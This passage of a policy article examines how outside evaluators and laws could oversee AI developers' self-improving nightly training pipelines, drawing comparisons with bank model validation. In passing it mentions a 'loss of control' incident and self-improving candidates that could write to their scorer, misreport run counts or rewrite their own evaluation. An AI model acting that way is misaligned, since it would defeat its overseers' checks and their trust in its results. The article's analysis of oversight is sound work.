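|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Makes large developers document catastrophic risks and their safeguards | Yes, but without outside verification |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same | Yes, but without outside verification |
| California SB 813 | Signed in 2026 | Sets standards for independent verification organisations | Not by itself |
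| California AB 1405 | Signed in 2026 | Creates a registry of evaluators | Not by itself |
| EU AI Act | Detailed access rules in force since 10 August 2026 | Lets the European Commission inspect general-purpose models | Partly |
| White House Accord | Signed on 29 September 2026, voluntary | Commits six companies to monitoring and an independent auditor or evaluator | Yes, as OpenAI applies it |

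SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, so they apply to a dangerous self-modifying pipeline even before it has produced anything for sale. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* points out that neither law has a mechanism for checking in advance that companies follow the plans they publish. A law that required companies to disclose their profits without any auditing would have the same weakness.

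The two newer California laws help create a profession of evaluators, but they do not require developers to hire one, at least as Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes them. Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November 2026 whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the most powerful developers and define an adequate audit. Requiring embedded evaluators could bring internal loops under compulsory outside review. According to NPR, no law required third-party evaluations when the companies signed the White House Accord. The Accord is unenforceable, so it doesn't change that. OpenAI nevertheless presents its four assessments, which deal with training and internal use, as part of its commitments under the Accord.

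The EU has the strongest powers on the list. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets it demand source code, model weights and every level of access the developer's employees have, and more if necessary. The Commission can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the Commission's inspectors are doing. It also chooses any outside experts, though the developer may object to them, and it must consider any contracts they had with that or any other developer in at least the previous twelve months. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a provisional finding that the developer broke the law, even before it opens formal proceedings.

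These powers still suit a released model better than a nightly loop. The Act's duties attach to models that a company places on the EU market, so they probably don't cover a candidate kept inside the company unless it becomes part of a marketed model. An order that keeps a model off the market also does not stop the company from running the pipeline or using the model to build the next one.

Courts can also act, but only after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

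### A new version every night and a review that takes weeks

Suppose the nightly loop promotes one version a night. The 20 business days in the AEF-1 standard amount to four weeks, or 28 nights. By the time an evaluator finishes with one version, the pipeline has tested 2,800 more candidates and promoted 28 of them. Reviewing every promoted version would require 28 teams working at once, so this one pipeline could occupy most of the world's evaluators.

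Publication adds to the delay. METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July and published their summary 93 days later. OpenAI was expanding the system during the tests. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. Late publication does less harm if the developer learns of the faults early and fixes them, but outsiders always read about an older system.

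An evaluator can avoid much of this race by auditing the process instead of each version. The audit would check that the generator cannot reach the scorer, that the quota counts every run, that the right people hold the signing keys and that the rule for withdrawing a version has worked in rehearsal. These change less often than the agent does. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes periodic assessment of a whole company as much more promising than reviews of one model at its release. Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic audits of what changes slowly, such as governance, with extra reviews after a major release or incident and automatic monitoring of what changes daily. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse when one of them no longer held. In the nightly loop, the approval could lapse as soon as the digest of the scoring code changed, which a program could check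 every night.

A process audit cannot establish that a particular version is good, because even a well-run gate sometimes accepts a bad candidate. It is also of little use where candidates can rewrite the evaluation itself, since the process then changes as fast as the versions it produces.

Reviewing only large changes would save more work. Charnock and colleagues suggest basic access for minor updates and the deepest access for step changes in ability. Each version has to be compared with the last reviewed one, or small changes could add up unnoticed, as they can at the Infinity Machine's gate. If a gain of 5 points triggers a review and the pipeline gains 1 point a night, a review is due every fifth night, which is again too often when each takes four weeks. Size is also a poor guide to danger. An edit that lets the agent send email may add nothing to its score, so any change to permissions,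 the scorer or the gate should trigger a review, however small.

The remaining option is to pause between generations and let the evaluator finish. If the loop runs for $n$ nights and then stops for a 28-night review, it is active for a share of

$$\frac{n}{n+28}$$

of the time, or 52% with 30 nights between reviews and 76% with 90. The developer could lose less by letting the search continue on an isolated branch and keeping the new versions out of use until the review ends, but it might then have to discard that work if the reviewed version had a fault. Pausing is the surest way to review a version before the company relies on its successors. It is also the hardest to sustain alone, because a rival that doesn't pause gains a month each time, and none of the rules in the table requires it.

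The National Law Review suggests the lighter requirement of documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor, with a named senior person accountable for the system. One signature a night is feasible, but signing without a review is more likely to establish who is responsible for a fault than to find one.

### Model validation in banks

Banks have dealt with a similar problem for much longer, because they use models to grant loans, detect money laundering and estimate losses. US regulators had published guidance on examining credit-scoring models by 1997. In 2011 they issued broader guidance, SR 11-7, which told banks to have models checked by people who had not built them and had no stake in their approval, to review each model at least once a year and to validate any change large enough to be material. The validators were often bank employees, and government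 examiners audited how well the bank managed the whole process.

On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the guidance in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it, according to the regulator quoted in Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). It also excludes generative and agentic AI, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) notes, so it would not cover a bank that ran the nightly loop on its own coding agent. AI regulators could still borrow banking's tested way of organising reviews, but they have no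 current US banking rule to copy.

Long use does not prove that validation worked, either. The 2011 guidance covered the large US banks at the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group. Losses that validators prevent rarely become public, but failures do. In January 2012, less than a year after the guidance appeared, reviewers at JPMorgan approved a new model that roughly halved the estimated risk of a credit portfolio. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year. The bank's own investigation found a spreadsheet that divided by a sum instead of an average, and some evidence that the reviewers had hurried under pressure from the business. One case is weak evidence of how often validation succeeds, but this one failed even though the reviewers had full access, an official mandate and a model that did not change during the review.

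### The case against compulsory outside control

Cost is the weakest objection for a large company. Hyperdimensional puts the average fee for a financial audit below 0.1% of a public company's revenue, although the figure came from an AI tool's analysis of official filings. An AI audit would probably cost more, because evaluators need computing power and the developer has to assign engineers to help them. This expense would burden a small developer far more than Anthropic or OpenAI. Qualified auditors are also scarce, and money cannot quickly fix that. If a law required audits next year, unqualified firms would fill part of the demand.

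Leaks are a more serious worry. AI companies fear that evaluators could pass secrets to competitors, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that someone who works with several developers may do so unintentionally. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they systematically probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Companies can reduce the risk without refusing access. During the test of OpenAI's monitoring, staff accompanied the two researchers, whose company-issued devices never left the premises. Such precautions do less to protect information that evaluators remember. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people moving between evaluators and developers in either direction.

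The tests may not be good enough to write into law. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that results become less accurate as systems become more complex. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, the three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis. Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

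Hyperdimensional concludes from this kind of uncertainty that officials should not set technical standards now, because doing so would probably make safety practices worse. This is a good argument against a law that fixes which tests a model must pass, but a much weaker one against a law that lets an outsider check whether a company did what it said it would. An auditor can find out whether the generator could write to the scorer's folder, or whether 100 declared candidates were really 140, without a mature science of AI. Hyperdimensional itself favours this kind of auditing.

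A bad audit can be worse than none if people rely on it. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI audits with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool. This would end direct payment, but a developer that could choose its evaluator or decide how much the evaluator saw would keep much of its influence over the evaluation.
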